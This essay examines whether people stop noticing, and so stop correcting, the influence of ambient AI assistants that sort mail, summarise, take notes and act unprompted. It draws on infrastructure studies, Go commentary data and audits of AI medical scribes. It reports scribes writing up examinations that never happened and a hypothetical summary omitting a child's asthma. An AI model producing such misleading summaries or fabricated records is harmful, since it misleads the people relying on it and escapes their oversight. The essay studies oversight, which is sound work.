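# Ambient AI Assistants and the Oversight of Influence People No Longer Notice

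## What is an ambient AI assistant, and why might it be hard to oversee?

An ambient AI assistant is an AI system that works continuously in the background of other tools or settings, without a person invoking it for each task. It might rank someone's incoming mail, take notes during a meeting, or spot a rise in the internet bill and look for a cheaper deal. Most people first used generative AI through a chatbot, which answers when somebody types a question. In 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released assistants that keep working when nobody has asked them anything.

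Such an assistant stands between a person and much of what reaches them. AI mediation is any step in which an AI system selects, orders, summarises, words or carries out something between a person and the world. Spam filters and chatbots both mediate. An ambient assistant, however, acts without waiting for a request, so the person has no request to remember afterwards. Noticeability is how likely a person in ordinary use is to register the mediation. Oversight is the ability of a user, an institution or an outside auditor to find out what a system does, judge it and correct it. The worry is that people who have stopped noticing an ambient assistant's influence are badly placed to correct it.

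### Assistants that nobody has to ask

*The New Social Image* (2026), a study of how AI at work affects the way people see themselves and their colleagues, uses three categories of AI systems from earlier research. A reactive system acts only on command, as Siri and Alexa did for most of their history. A proactive system starts an interaction without being asked but leaves the action to the user. An autonomous system acts without waiting for confirmation. Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, also emphasizes the absence of a request, and defines proactive systems as those that infer a user's context, anticipate needs or risks, and begin to deliver information or take action at an appropriate time.

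However, people use the word "proactive" loosely. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a workshop paper in human–computer interaction, Zargham and Ferguson (2026) complain that it is applied to simple reminders and recommendation systems, and that design and evaluation methods still come largely from the era of reactive systems. Those methods are a problem for oversight because a test that grades answers to questions can't assess what an assistant does without being asked.

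*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a test bed for such assistants, includes a simple one made of two agents. The first monitors the user's actions and incoming notifications with read-only tools, and ends each turn by either waiting or sending the user a proposal. If the user accepts, the second agent carries out the task and sends no message until it has finished or found the task impossible. If the user declines, the assistant goes back to observing. The user can therefore control the assistant only by accepting or declining its proposals, and has nothing to accept or decline when it waits.

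Google offers both assistants that respond to requests and assistants that act without being asked each time. *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (Kim, 2026) announced Gmail Live, which searches the inbox in answer to a spoken question, and new functions for AI Inbox, which picks out the most important updates and urgent tasks and drafts replies for the user to review. It also introduced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs around the clock once the user has switched it on. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) promotes the agent with the example of a busy parent. Spark goes through the school's emails so that the parent doesn't miss a deadline, and it keeps working when the laptop is closed or the phone is locked.

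Meta followed in September with Muse, which people talk to in a chat thread. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta designed it to be more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that it will make suggestions "unprompted" and act on details a person mentioned only once. For example, Muse might turn a recipe video someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

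OpenAI's equivalent is called dots. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced them on 29 September as "always-on agents" that make progress between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. A month later, dots began texting some American subscribers with updates that might be relevant to them. When OpenAI extended dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on the access a user grants. OpenAI's announcement of that change, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, said that dots "find ways to help before you ask" and are now on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, where they had been off by default in September.

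Siri AI is a milder case. Apple announced it in June (Apple, 2026) and released it on 14 September. People mostly call on it by voice or with a button. But it also proofreads automatically as they type, in most third-party apps as well as Apple's own, and when it drafts a message it copies the punctuation and tone the user normally uses with that recipient. In *The AI Assistant Wars*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) considers it far weaker than Muse or dots, but points out that it comes installed on practically every Apple device. Whether people notice it may depend more on its being preinstalled than on how it compares with rivals, since nobody has to decide to start using a proofreader that is already running.

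The word "ambient" has its own use in medicine. Connect Care's *Ambient AI*, a definition from a Canadian health-record system, describes tools that operate quietly in the background without explicit commands, and its first example is the automatic documentation of conversations. An ambient medical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. OpenAI has a similar plugin for office meetings that takes notes and saves a summary with action items. OpenAI deletes the audio once the notes are ready, which protects the people in the room but leaves a participant who doubts the summary with no recording to check it against.

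The companies have built controls into these assistants. Spark is designed to ask for approval before it sends an email or adds a calendar event. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it shows the user a full audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. A separate agent called Sentinel, on the same virtual machine, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. OpenAI lets users define what a dot may do on its own. As the companies describe them, these approvals cover outgoing messages, bookings and payments. Sorting and summarising affect what the user sees, but no company describes its assistant asking for approval before ranking one message above another.

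### What one person can miss in a morning's mail

Take Ruth, who handles repairs for a housing association and whose assistant manages her mail. Overnight it sorts new messages by importance, summarises each in a line, and drafts replies in her usual tone. In one message, a tenant describes a damp bedroom wall at some length and mentions near the end that his daughter's asthma has got worse. The assistant ranks the message nineteenth out of twenty-six, summarises it as "Tenant asks when repairs will start", and drafts a reply giving the standard six-week wait. Ruth reads the summary, changes a word in the draft and sends it.

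She may not realize that AI is involved at all. If her employer switched the assistant on, she could easily assume that a setting in the mail program determines the order of the list. The tenant is even less likely to know, because he gets a reply in Ruth's voice with no sign that software wrote it. Wearable devices produce the same imbalance. For *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face*, Loeffler (2026) interviewed the computer scientist Irtaza Shahid about smart glasses. Shahid observed that the wearer knows about the sensing device "while the people around them may not".

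Ruth may also know that she has an assistant but not notice that a particular judgement came from it. When she tells a colleague, "Nothing urgent this morning," she thinks she is describing her mail, but she is repeating the assistant's ranking. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) expects email to turn into a to-do list that the assistant curates. Such a list makes this mistake more likely because each line combines a task with the judgement that it deserves attention.

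The hardest thing for Ruth to notice is that AI has changed her mind or her choice. If asked later, she might say correctly that the assistant wrote the summary and still believe that the six-week answer was her own decision. To find out whether the summary changed her answer, she would have to know what she would have done after reading the whole message, but she never read it. She can't work this out by introspection, which is why researchers run experiments that give AI help to some people and withhold it from others.

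Someone can know one of these things without knowing the others. Ruth would learn from a banner reading "AI summary" that AI is present and where the sentence came from, but not that she would have sent a surveyor round that day if she hadn't seen the summary.

### From not noticing to not correcting

Set out in steps, the worry about oversight is this:

1. Users correct an assistant's influence only if they suspect that something is wrong with it.
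2. They suspect that something is wrong only if they notice the influence.
3. Routine use erodes noticing.
4. Therefore routine use erodes correction by users.

The claim about routine use is empirical. Scholars in science and technology studies have long described how people stop noticing the infrastructure their work depends on, and there is some direct evidence from AI. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) examined ten years of Korean YouTube commentary on the board game Go, which AI now plays far better than the best humans. By the study's fourth phase, the channel BadukTV showed a graph of each player's chance of winning for 97.99% of its broadcast time, while the share of spoken sentences that drew attention to AI had fallen to 2.63%. This is consistent with the claim but doesn't settle it, because the study counted what commentators said, and viewers who already assume that a computer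 produces the graph need no reminder, whereas Ruth's tenant makes no such assumption.

Current products also provide some evidence to the contrary, since they are far from quiet. Siegler reports being amazed almost daily by the agents' "proactive pings", and a person whose phone keeps buzzing with an assistant's suggestions has not forgotten that it exists. Some of that is surely novelty, since Muse and dots have been on the market for about three months. But a ping tells the user only about what the assistant has put forward. Siegler describes the agents as monitoring the user's inbox, calendar and to-do list and working out what to nudge the user about. The user gets no nudge about anything else, including the tenant's asthmatic daughter.

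The premise that suspicion requires noticing can be disputed, even though it sounds like a logical truth. If the tenant phones, furious, Ruth could look up his message and trace the problem back to the summary and the ranking. She would have noticed the harm first, without thinking of AI. A defender of the premise can reply that she could do this only because the harm came back to her through someone she could identify. If the tenant had given up and bought a dehumidifier, she would have had nothing to trace. So the premise looks strongest for influences that harm people other than the user, or whose harm is spread so thinly that no single outcome stands out.

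The claim that correction requires suspicion is easier to attack, because people can routinely check things they trust, as accountants do when they reconcile books. An approval request from Muse lets the user stop an email whether or not anything seems wrong, and a habit of reading every fifth message in full would give the user a similar chance to catch errors in summaries. Such checks can catch errors that nobody suspected, but only if people really do check. Ruth had a draft in front of her, and she changed one word. How often people examine what they approve is again an empirical question, and a company cannot answer it by providing an approval button.

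Even someone who grants every premise should be careful with the conclusion. If each correction needs a suspicion and each suspicion needs noticing, then across all the cases an assistant handles

P(user corrects) ≤ P(user suspects) ≤ P(user notices).

Ruth can thus correct a summary only if she notices the assistant's part in it, but she could notice it much less often and still make as many corrections. Suppose she notices it in 60 summaries out of 100 and corrects 4. If habit reduces the 60 to 30, she can still correct the same 4, as long as they are among the 30. The argument therefore depends on a further assumption, that as her attention fades she misses faulty summaries as well as sound ones. This is doubtful for gross errors, since she would probably notice a summary that named the wrong tenant, however used to the assistant she was. It is far more plausible for a small bias in what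 the summaries prioritize, which recurs every morning and never looks like an error.

### Users and auditors

This conclusion applies to users. An auditor looks for influence deliberately, so can find it even when it doesn't attract attention. Someone auditing Ruth's assistant could submit the same repair request under twenty different surnames, or compare how it ranks messages from tenants and managers across a thousand inboxes. Ruth sees only one inbox in one order, but she knows things the auditor doesn't, such as that this building has a history of damp and that this tenant rarely complains. The auditor might establish that the system pushes long messages down the list and still be unable to say whether this tenant's message belonged at the top.

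Privacy protections can keep auditors out, though. Meta plans a version of Muse that encrypts a person's data and conversations with a key that only that person holds, so that even the company cannot read them. An auditor could then test Muse on invented inboxes, but would need each user's consent to see what it did in a real one. Forlini also reports that in November OpenAI began to route a dot's tasks to different underlying models depending on what each task demands, so an auditor must first establish which model handled which message.

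Users seem to want fairly modest things from an assistant. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes a formative study in which a hidden person, the "Wizard", played the part of the assistant. Participants wanted to know what it had attended to and why it had stepped in, and they wanted a say in what it could observe. One remarked that help a person welcomes at one point in a session may be unwelcome at another. An explanation of why an assistant stepped in covers only the occasions when it did. A complete log, such as Muse's audit trail, could cover more, and it would serve an auditor and a user equally well if both read it. But an auditor reads the log as part of the job, while Ruth has no reason to open it on an ordinary morning.

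## How do infrastructures come to be taken for granted?

People stopped noticing the systems they depend on long before ambient assistants existed. The best-known account of how this happens comes from science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines how technical systems and social arrangements shape each other. The account grew out of a failed software project, the Worm Community System, which American computer scientists built in the early 1990s for biologists who study the worm *C. elegans*. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and her colleague Karen Ruhleder joined the project as ethnographers to see how laboratories took up the system, but most laboratories did not adopt it.

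### Software that biologists liked and didn't use

About 1,400 people in some 120 laboratories around the world worked on the worm. They were a close-knit group who posted frozen worms to one another and shared findings in a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. The Worm Community System put much of their shared knowledge in one place, linking a genetic map to pictures of the worm's anatomy, a directory of scientists, the newsletter and researchers' own annotations. Several biologists worked closely with the designers, who changed the software when they asked.

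*Steps Towards an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1994) draws on interviews and observation with more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories to study the Worm Community System, software built for sharing their research. Most praised the system, but most had not signed on to it. Many preferred Gopher, a simpler and less powerful program for finding documents on the internet. One of the ethnographers spent almost a week in a large city looking for a user to observe. Everyone she spoke to knew of somebody in another laboratory who was using the system, but she found only people who expected to start "any day now".

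Money or information alone could remove some of the obstacles. The software ran best on a UNIX workstation, and at one laboratory that machine belonged to the plant geneticists upstairs, who let the worm researchers use it on evenings and weekends. Other obstacles came from clashing choices. Biologists mostly used Macs, and one graduate student said that a labmate had needed three months to get something to print under UNIX. When the student rang the campus computer centre for help with the installation, the centre advised finding "a UNIX guy" and buying him some pizza.

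Money didn't reliably help laboratories use the system. One of the richest had a large grant to connect all the biologists on its campus, but couldn't run the system because it was still waiting for cables and machines. One of the poorest had outdated PCs but used the system actively because its head enjoyed tinkering.

There were also disagreements that no technician could have settled. The ethnographers suggested updating the *Gazette* continuously, which would have been easy. Among biologists racing rivals to the same gene, some strongly supported the idea, but others said that without deadlines they would never get round to writing or reading anything. People also thought a directory of who was working on what would be useful, but then worried that it would help rivals scoop them.

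When biologists asked how to get started, a designer might tell them to "just throw up X Windows" and download the file. These instructions were complete for anyone who knew UNIX, but a biologist had to find out what X Windows was, which version to get, and whether learning it was worth the time. The designers had forgotten ever learning these things, so they could not easily see what the instructions left out.

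### One person's infrastructure is another's obstacle

Star and Ruhleder wrote in 1994 that infrastructure is always "a relation, never a thing", rejecting the common picture of it as something that is built and then sinks into the background, like railway track. In STS, the word has since come to mean a system that others rely on as background for their own work. *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996), the longer version of their study, gives the example of a household's water. A cook relies on it to make dinner without thinking about it, while a plumber works on the same pipes and a city planner treats them as a variable in an equation. By this standard, the Worm Community System they studied never became infrastructure for most worm biologists, and they thought that in its original form it probably never would.

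It follows that some people notice an infrastructure that others don't. Star's later example, in *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999), is a staircase, which most people climb without thinking but which stops someone in a wheelchair. Ruth takes her mail assistant for granted, while the technician who looks after it sees a list of settings and fault reports, and the tenant with the damp bedroom finds it an obstacle.

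In one respect, however, the tenant is worse off than the wheelchair user, who can see that the stairs are in the way. The tenant sees only a polite reply in Ruth's voice. Star's examples suggest that the people an infrastructure fails will be the ones who notice it. This gives some hope for oversight, since they also have the best reason to complain, but only if they encounter the obstacle themselves.

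The media scholar David Hesmondhalgh calls the relational definition of infrastructure fundamentally incoherent. Hesmondhalgh (2022), in *The Infrastructural Turn in Media and Internet Research*, takes up an objection from Frederiksen and Schmidt that if infrastructure is infrastructure only while somebody uses it as such, then a chair is a chair only while somebody sits on it. Besides, the cook, the plumber and the planner presumably all understand that one system delivers the water. The critics seem right that the pipes don't become a different kind of thing when the plumber arrives. But whether someone attends to the pipes still depends on what that person is trying to do, and only this more modest claim matters for oversight. Ruth may know that an assistant sorts her mail, as the cook knows about the waterworks, and still not think of it while she is reading.

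### Nine properties and one mail assistant

In 1996, Star and Ruhleder also listed eight properties of infrastructure. By 1999 Star had added a ninth, about how infrastructure changes. One of the original eight, "transparency", has a confusing name today, because in debates about AI the word usually means that outsiders can inspect a system. Star and Ruhleder meant nearly the opposite, that users can focus on their task without noticing the system.

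| Property | Meaning | Ruth's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | It sits inside other structures and technologies | Fits: it works inside the mail program |
| Transparency | Users don't have to assemble it for each task | Fits: Ruth never has to call on it |
| Reach or scope | It extends beyond one event or one site | Fits: it handles every message, every day |
| Built on an installed base | It grows on older systems and inherits their limits | Fits: it depends on email, and misses what tenants say on the phone |
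| Links with conventions of practice | It shapes people's habits and they shape it | Half fits: it copies Ruth's tone, but tenants still write as they always did |
| Learned as part of membership | Newcomers come to take it for granted as they join a group | Does not yet hold |
| Embodiment of standards | It connects to other systems in standard ways | Fits badly: email has standards, but "urgent" has none |
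| Becomes visible upon breakdown | People notice it when it fails | Fits an outage, but perhaps not a bad summary |
| Fixed in modular increments | It changes piece by piece, through negotiation | Fits badly: the vendor can change it for everyone at once |

Hesmondhalgh finds the list of infrastructure's properties banal and complains that "organization" or "culture" could replace "infrastructure" in several entries. That is fair for embeddedness and reach, which almost any office software would satisfy, but the list is more useful for the properties the assistant doesn't fit.

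Star and Ruhleder link familiarity with an infrastructure to membership in a group. Strangers have to learn about the infrastructure, and new members gradually acquire the familiarity that older members already have. Assistants such as Muse and dots are too new for any generation of housing officers to have learned the job with one. They may also differ from earlier infrastructures in a lasting way, because each assistant adapts to its user, whereas generations of typists learned the same keyboard. Ruth and a colleague could both get into the habit of trusting the top of their lists while those lists rank the same kind of message differently. Neither would find this out unless they compared screens.

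In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) counted more than two hundred formal internet standards involved in sending an email. These standards are public, so an engineer who suspects that a message went astray can look up how mail servers are supposed to behave. Nobody has published a standard for what makes a repair request urgent, so an engineer who suspects that requests are ranked wrongly has nothing to compare the ranking with.

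Star's ninth property, that infrastructure changes only gradually, matters most for oversight. She argued that infrastructure is large and layered and means different things in different places, so nobody can change it from above, and every alteration takes time and negotiation. A kitchen socket will accept the same plug next year, but a company that runs an assistant on its own servers can change the model behind it, as OpenAI did with dots in November. Ruth could spend months learning how far to trust her assistant's summaries, then carry that trust over to a system that summarises differently.

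### How a category comes to look natural

Naturalisation is the process by which a community stops treating an arrangement as something people made and takes it for granted. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied it through classification systems, such as lists of diseases, racial categories under apartheid, and lists of the tasks nurses perform. They argue that it happens at different speeds in different groups and is never complete, because there are always newcomers and outsiders who don't find the arrangement obvious.

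To study something naturalised, a researcher has to reverse the process by deliberately bringing the background system into the foreground. Bowker calls this research method infrastructural inversion. The length of a concert is a simple example. Audiences, parking attendants, ticket takers and the people who rent out the hall all take it for granted that a concert lasts about three hours. Anyone who tries to stage an eight-hour piece soon discovers how many arrangements depend on the usual length and how hard they are to change.

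Bowker and Star carried out a much larger inversion on the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list that governments and hospitals around the world use to record illness and death. Someone reading a national table of deaths sees how many were from heart failure and how many from stroke, and takes these to be what people die of. Bowker and Star used the archives of the World Health Organization and its predecessors in Geneva to trace the list back through its revisions, made roughly every ten years since the 1890s.

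The classification of causes of death came out of a long series of compromises. In 1650, English record-keepers attributed 696 deaths to being "aged" and 9 to grief. By 1930, the death of a starving adult counted as a misfortune and that of a starving child as homicide. A statistical committee had to decide when life begins, and used weight and the number of attempted breaths. Some cultures accept spirit possession as a cause of death but Western medicine does not, so officials could record such a death under "non-existent disease".

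The doctors who fill in death certificates make compromises too. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and full instructions would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. Doctors mostly find the task boring and fall back on favourite categories, which vary by region. Autopsy results often disagree with the code on the certificate. If the family is going to read it, a doctor may record syphilis as heart failure, or suicide as a stroke. These compromises are no longer visible once a statistician adds up the certificates. The total for heart failure then looks like a simple count of cases, although it may include deaths recorded that way to spare the family.

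The top of Ruth's inbox looks natural in much the same way. "Urgent" is a category, and engineers' choices and Ruth's past behaviour determine what goes into it, but on the screen it just looks like the order of the mail. Bowker and Star hold that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They think this is unavoidable, but that it is still an ethical choice and people should know somebody is making it. They mention email filters, which can lose whatever doesn't fit their categories.

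The comparison is limited because the ICD's committees left papers in Geneva, while an assistant may have no such records. If its model learned from examples which messages people open first, there may have been no meeting where anyone decided that a child's asthma, mentioned near the end, counts for less than a subject line in capitals. An inversion of Ruth's assistant would therefore have to rely much more on testing how it behaves.

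Making background work visible also has drawbacks, as the nursing case illustrates. Hospitals used to include nurses' work in the cost of the room, which led one nurse to protest, "I am not a bed!" Nursing researchers in Iowa therefore listed 336 interventions, from cough enhancement to humour, so that the work would appear in the records. Bowker and Star observe that the same list makes it easier for managers to monitor nurses, break up their tasks and give some of them to lower-paid staff. A log of everything Ruth's assistant did would likewise show her employer which messages she never opened, so she might reasonably prefer a slightly less detailed log.

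### The tool that disappears

While Star was asking how systems fade from attention, some computer designers were trying to make this happen. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote that the most profound technologies are those that disappear. He gave a psychological explanation, that people stop being aware of something once they have learned it well enough, as when they read a street sign without noticing that they are doing so. A car contains dozens of small electric motors, and Weiser remarked that an attentive driver might be able to tell when each one started but would have no reason to. In *The World Is Not a Desktop* (1994), he compared a good tool to a pair of glasses, because the wearer looks at the world and not at the lenses.

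Weiser linked this to the philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger described a carpenter who is absorbed in the work and does not think about the hammer. He called a tool used in this way "ready-to-hand". The carpenter notices the hammer as an object only when something goes wrong, such as when it breaks or is missing. Star and Ruhleder also use "ready-to-hand" to describe a technology that has become infrastructure for somebody.

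Weiser's ideal is hard to fault for glasses and motors, but harder to defend for a tool that selects what its user sees. Glasses sharpen everything in front of the wearer and don't favour one tenant over another. If Ruth looks through her assistant as she would through a lens, she sees the nineteenth message out of twenty-six, and she would have good reason to notice that. Weiser himself disliked software agents. In the 1994 essay he objected that a computer one has to talk to is too much the centre of attention. An ambient assistant is still a software agent, but it escapes this objection because it no longer waits for anyone to talk to it, which makes it unobtrusive in the way he wanted.

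Weiser's psychological explanation also omits the role of design. HIIG's *How the infrastructure of the internet disappeared* (2013), a post from a research institute in Berlin, describes how the internet faded from view in countries such as Germany. In the mid-1990s, going online meant a noisy modem, several cables and a fixed place to sit. Wireless routers removed most of the cables, and smartphones removed the need to sit in one place. Eventually people no longer had to do anything to connect, because apps fetched data whether or not their owner meant to go online. People had grown used to connecting, but designers had also removed the moment at which they might have noticed it.

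Design can stop people noticing an assistant's influence sooner than habit does. If noticing fades only through habit, Ruth should be most alert in her first weeks with the assistant, and her employer would have some time to put checks in place. But if designers have already removed the step where users ask the assistant for something, users may not notice its influence even at the start. A housing officer whose employer switched the assistant on overnight could take the new order of the list for granted on the first morning.

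### Infrastructure in plain view

The anthropologist Brian Larkin considers the claim that infrastructure is invisible until it breaks "flatly untenable", a view Hesmondhalgh cites with approval. Dams, pylons and bridges are among the most conspicuous things people build, and some infrastructure is built partly to be seen. Larkin's study of Nigeria describes how colonial rulers brought in mobile cinemas and radio as part of a project to impose Western modernity on their subjects. People had to notice these technologies for them to serve as a demonstration of modernity.

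In other places, people notice infrastructure because they are constantly repairing it. In *Internet-human infrastructures*, Jacobs and Dye (2020) describe StreetNet, a network that thousands of volunteers in Havana ran for themselves when few Cubans could get onto the World Wide Web. Its cables hung between houses, visible from the street. Users had to work constantly to keep it running, and so did relatives and neighbours who didn't use it. An earlier article by Dye and colleagues is titled *If it Rains, Ask Grandma to Disconnect the Nano*, and a grandmother with that job was probably well aware of the network.

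Jacobs and Dye cite Star and Ruhleder's 1994 paper for the traditional view that infrastructure is invisible and seamless. This is a little unfair, since that paper opens by attacking the image of infrastructure sinking into an invisible background. But the 1996 version does refer to the "normally invisible quality of working infrastructure", which is false as a general claim because it treats the reliable networks of rich countries as the norm.

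People do still tend to stop attending to a system under certain conditions: it works reliably, somebody else maintains it, and their own task lies elsewhere. All three conditions held for the cook, but none held reliably in Havana. Ruth's assistant meets the last two. Its reliability is more doubtful, but her attention depends on whether it seems to work, and a smoothly written summary seems to work very well even when it leaves out the asthma.

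People can also see an infrastructure without seeing who has power over it. They can look at a pylon, for example, without learning who sets the price of electricity. Anyone in the street could see StreetNet's cables, but it was much harder to see who had power over the network. People who controlled the junctions between neighbourhoods could charge others for the connection, and those on the outskirts, where there were few alternative routes, were the most likely to do so. Dye interviewed 46 people and spent hundreds of hours with the network, and uncovered parts of this human organisation that earlier technical measurements had missed.

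AI summaries are visible, like the pylon. They sit at the top of the message, and some carry a label. But Ruth can't see why the summary mentions the start date and leaves out the asthma. Larkin's objection therefore refutes the idea that an assistant must disappear from the screen to escape scrutiny, but it doesn't resolve the worry about the assistant's judgements.

The Havana case is also somewhat encouraging. The junction-keepers on the outskirts had the most opportunity to exploit their neighbours, but their neighbours were also more likely to know who they were, and Jacobs and Dye found that this restrained them. Users who knew little about network engineering could still put pressure on the right person. The tenant whose message came nineteenth, by contrast, can complain only to Ruth, who believes she made the decision herself.

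## Does AI drop out of notice as it becomes routine?

If AI follows the course of water pipes and wireless routers, people should notice it less the longer they live with it. Korean Go commentary offers an unusually long record for testing this. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Within a few years, professionals could use free programs such as KataGo to see, in seconds, a recommended move and each side's chance of winning. Korean commentators have worked alongside these programs ever since, and in *When AI Becomes Routine* Haewoon Kwak studied how the commentators talk about them.

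### Ten years of Go commentary

Kwak gathered 609 YouTube videos from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours, from two cable broadcasters and five channels run by Go experts. Only BadukTV, one of the broadcasters, has an archive covering the whole decade, so the comparison over time depends mostly on it. Kwak divided the decade into four phases: the two months before AlphaGo's victory, the shock that lasted until the end of 2017, the spread of AI analysis from 2018 to 2020, and routine use from 2021.

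To find sentences about AI, Kwak transcribed the videos with speech-recognition software and searched for keywords. A sentence counted if it named AI or a particular program, or if it mentioned a program's output, such as the win-rate graph, a lead of "1.6 points", or the "blue spot" that marks the program's top-rated move. The search excluded remarks about players' past records, which can also mention win rates. Kwak checked 150 of the resulting sentences by hand and judged 145 to be correctly identified. In another 255 sentences, the search had missed three references to AI.

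The win-rate graph was on screen for an average of 98% of the time in 54 broadcasts from the late phase, most of them from the cable channels. In the same phase, 2.63% of BadukTV's sentences were about AI, the highest share of the four phases.

| BadukTV | Share of all sentences that are about AI | Number of these | Only name AI | Only use its readings | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Feb 2016 | effectively 0 | – | – | – | – |
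| Mar 2016–2017 | 0.38% | 72 | 76.4% | 23.6% | 0% |
| 2018–2020 | 1.35% | 916 | 40.9% | 55.5% | 3.6% |
| 2021–2025 | 2.63% | 2,098 | 50.1% | 46.3% | 3.5% |

BadukTV's commentators named AI more often over the years. Kwak's rates per minute imply that they mentioned AI or a program by name about once every half hour in the shock phase and about every ten minutes in the routine phase.

The way commentators talked about AI did change. During the first AlphaGo game, when they were still discussing AI itself and making up their minds about it, one thought that it might take longer to catch up with humans than people had expected. By the routine phase, a commentator might say, "It says to block on this side now," using a Korean verb ending that reports speech without identifying the speaker, or watch the graph move and remark, "Oh, it widens a lot here." Kwak takes this as a sign that the community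 has naturalised the machine's judgement, so that commentators no longer treat it as one opinion among others.

The figures only partly support that reading. The share of AI sentences that only named AI fell from 76.4% to 40.9% and then recovered to 50.1%, and the first figure is based on just 72 sentences. BadukTV may also be unusual. When Kwak pooled it with the other broadcaster, K-Baduk, the share in the routine phase was 35.9%, and on the experts' own channels it was 25.2%. But there is no sign of a continuing decline. Across the four channels Kwak followed through the routine phase, the share varied between 26.5% and 32.1% from 2021 to 2025 without a trend.

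### Habit or good broadcasting?

Kwak also considers a more mundane explanation, that broadcasters avoid telling viewers what they can already see. A football commentator doesn't keep announcing the score while it is on screen. Kwak replies that Go commentators do keep reading out win rates and leads, and leave out only the word "AI". This doesn't seem enough to rule it out, because football commentators who give the score don't add that they got it from the scoreboard. Kwak accepts that transcripts alone can't show which explanation is right.

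The timing is another reason to suspect that the convention caused the drop in naming. Most of the drop came between the second and third phases, when KataGo's graphics were new to the screen. Before then, commentators had fewer readings to talk about. Kwak points out that a graphic was already visible about 87% of the time in six BadukTV videos from the third phase, so its arrival can't explain later changes. But the later change on BadukTV was a partial return to naming.

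The coding is also limited because Kwak did most of it alone, although a second coder who doesn't follow Go agreed almost perfectly about which sentences concerned AI. Keywords can't identify cases where a commentator says "This side looks good" while pointing at the program's recommended move. The sample also overrepresents big matches with large audiences.

The live chat gives some evidence of what viewers were aware of, apart from what the commentators said. Kwak found that about 20% of messages sent around the commentators' remarks about AI also mentioned AI, compared with 6% of messages from other moments in the same videos. Some viewers brought up the program when the commentator had only read out its numbers, and one complained that KataGo's reading "really is weak". With 619 messages, this evidence is no more than suggestive, but these viewers plainly hadn't forgotten that the numbers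 came from a program.

Naming the source gives people something to challenge. Kwak calls such mentions "hooks of contestability", where contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to question an AI-mediated outcome, have it reviewed and get it changed. If a commentator says that KataGo gives White a 55% chance, a viewer can ask whether KataGo misjudges this kind of position, whereas "White is at 55%" sounds like a fact about the board. Leaving out the source does little harm in Go, because the programs are nearly always right and little depends on them. But the summary "Tenant asks when repairs will start" also doesn't mention the assistant that wrote it, and that assistant had left out a child's asthma.

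### What app reviews can't show

*The AI Invisibility Effect* (Kraishan, 2026) used app reviews rather than a survey to study whether people know that a product contains AI. It searched 1.48 million reviews of 422 popular apps for 74 terms such as "machine learning", "GPT" and "smart reply". Although 47.4% of the apps had AI features, only 11.9% of the reviews contained any of the terms. Kraishan concludes that users are often unaware of the AI in their apps.

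The design can't support that conclusion. A reviewer who writes that an app keeps crashing may still know that it uses AI. The comparison is also uneven, because the 11.9% includes reviews of the 222 apps without AI, whose users had no AI feature to mention. Kraishan also reports collecting at most 1,000 reviews per app, which would give no more than 422,000 reviews, or 844,000 if the limit applied separately to Apple's store and Google's, but the analysis covers 1.48 million.

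Like the Go transcripts, the reviews show how often people mention AI without being asked. A proper survey would better measure whether people know that AI is present, but experiments would be needed to determine whether it has changed what they think or buy.

### Do doctors check what they sign?

Medicine has more direct evidence, because hospitals can record what a doctor does with an AI draft. A doctor is supposed to read an ambient scribe's note before signing it. The obvious danger is automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely once it seems reliable.

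Notes written by AI scribes contain errors for doctors to find. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. AI models then searched the notes for errors, and other AI models tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. In one of these consultations, the clinician said aloud that an examination wasn't possible, but the note described the rash anyway.

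The exact rate means little by itself because it depends on how strict a standard the reviewing models applied. Under different standards, Fox and colleagues found errors in 28% to 97% of a sample of notes. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which hospitals often provide. But two clinicians who judged separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts upheld 32 of 33 reported errors, so most of the errors seem to be real.

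It is much less clear how many of them doctors catch. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that a signature protects patients only if doctors are competent at reviewing drafts and actually do it. They say published research on ambient scribes establishes neither, because it mostly measures time and workload.

Doctors can find errors in AI-written notes when asked to look. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they evaluated. But that figure doesn't show how many errors they missed or how closely they read the other notes.

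Edit records offer some clues about how closely doctors check AI-drafted notes, but an unedited note looks the same whether the doctor read every line or none. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that doctors edit most drafts, partly to match the conventions of their specialty, so heavy editing doesn't prove that they are looking for errors. Clinicians with more complex cases and more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported putting more effort into corrections. If the scrutiny is part of the reason, people may check drafts more carefully when they expect someone else to check them too, which Ruth probably doesn't expect with a reply about damp.

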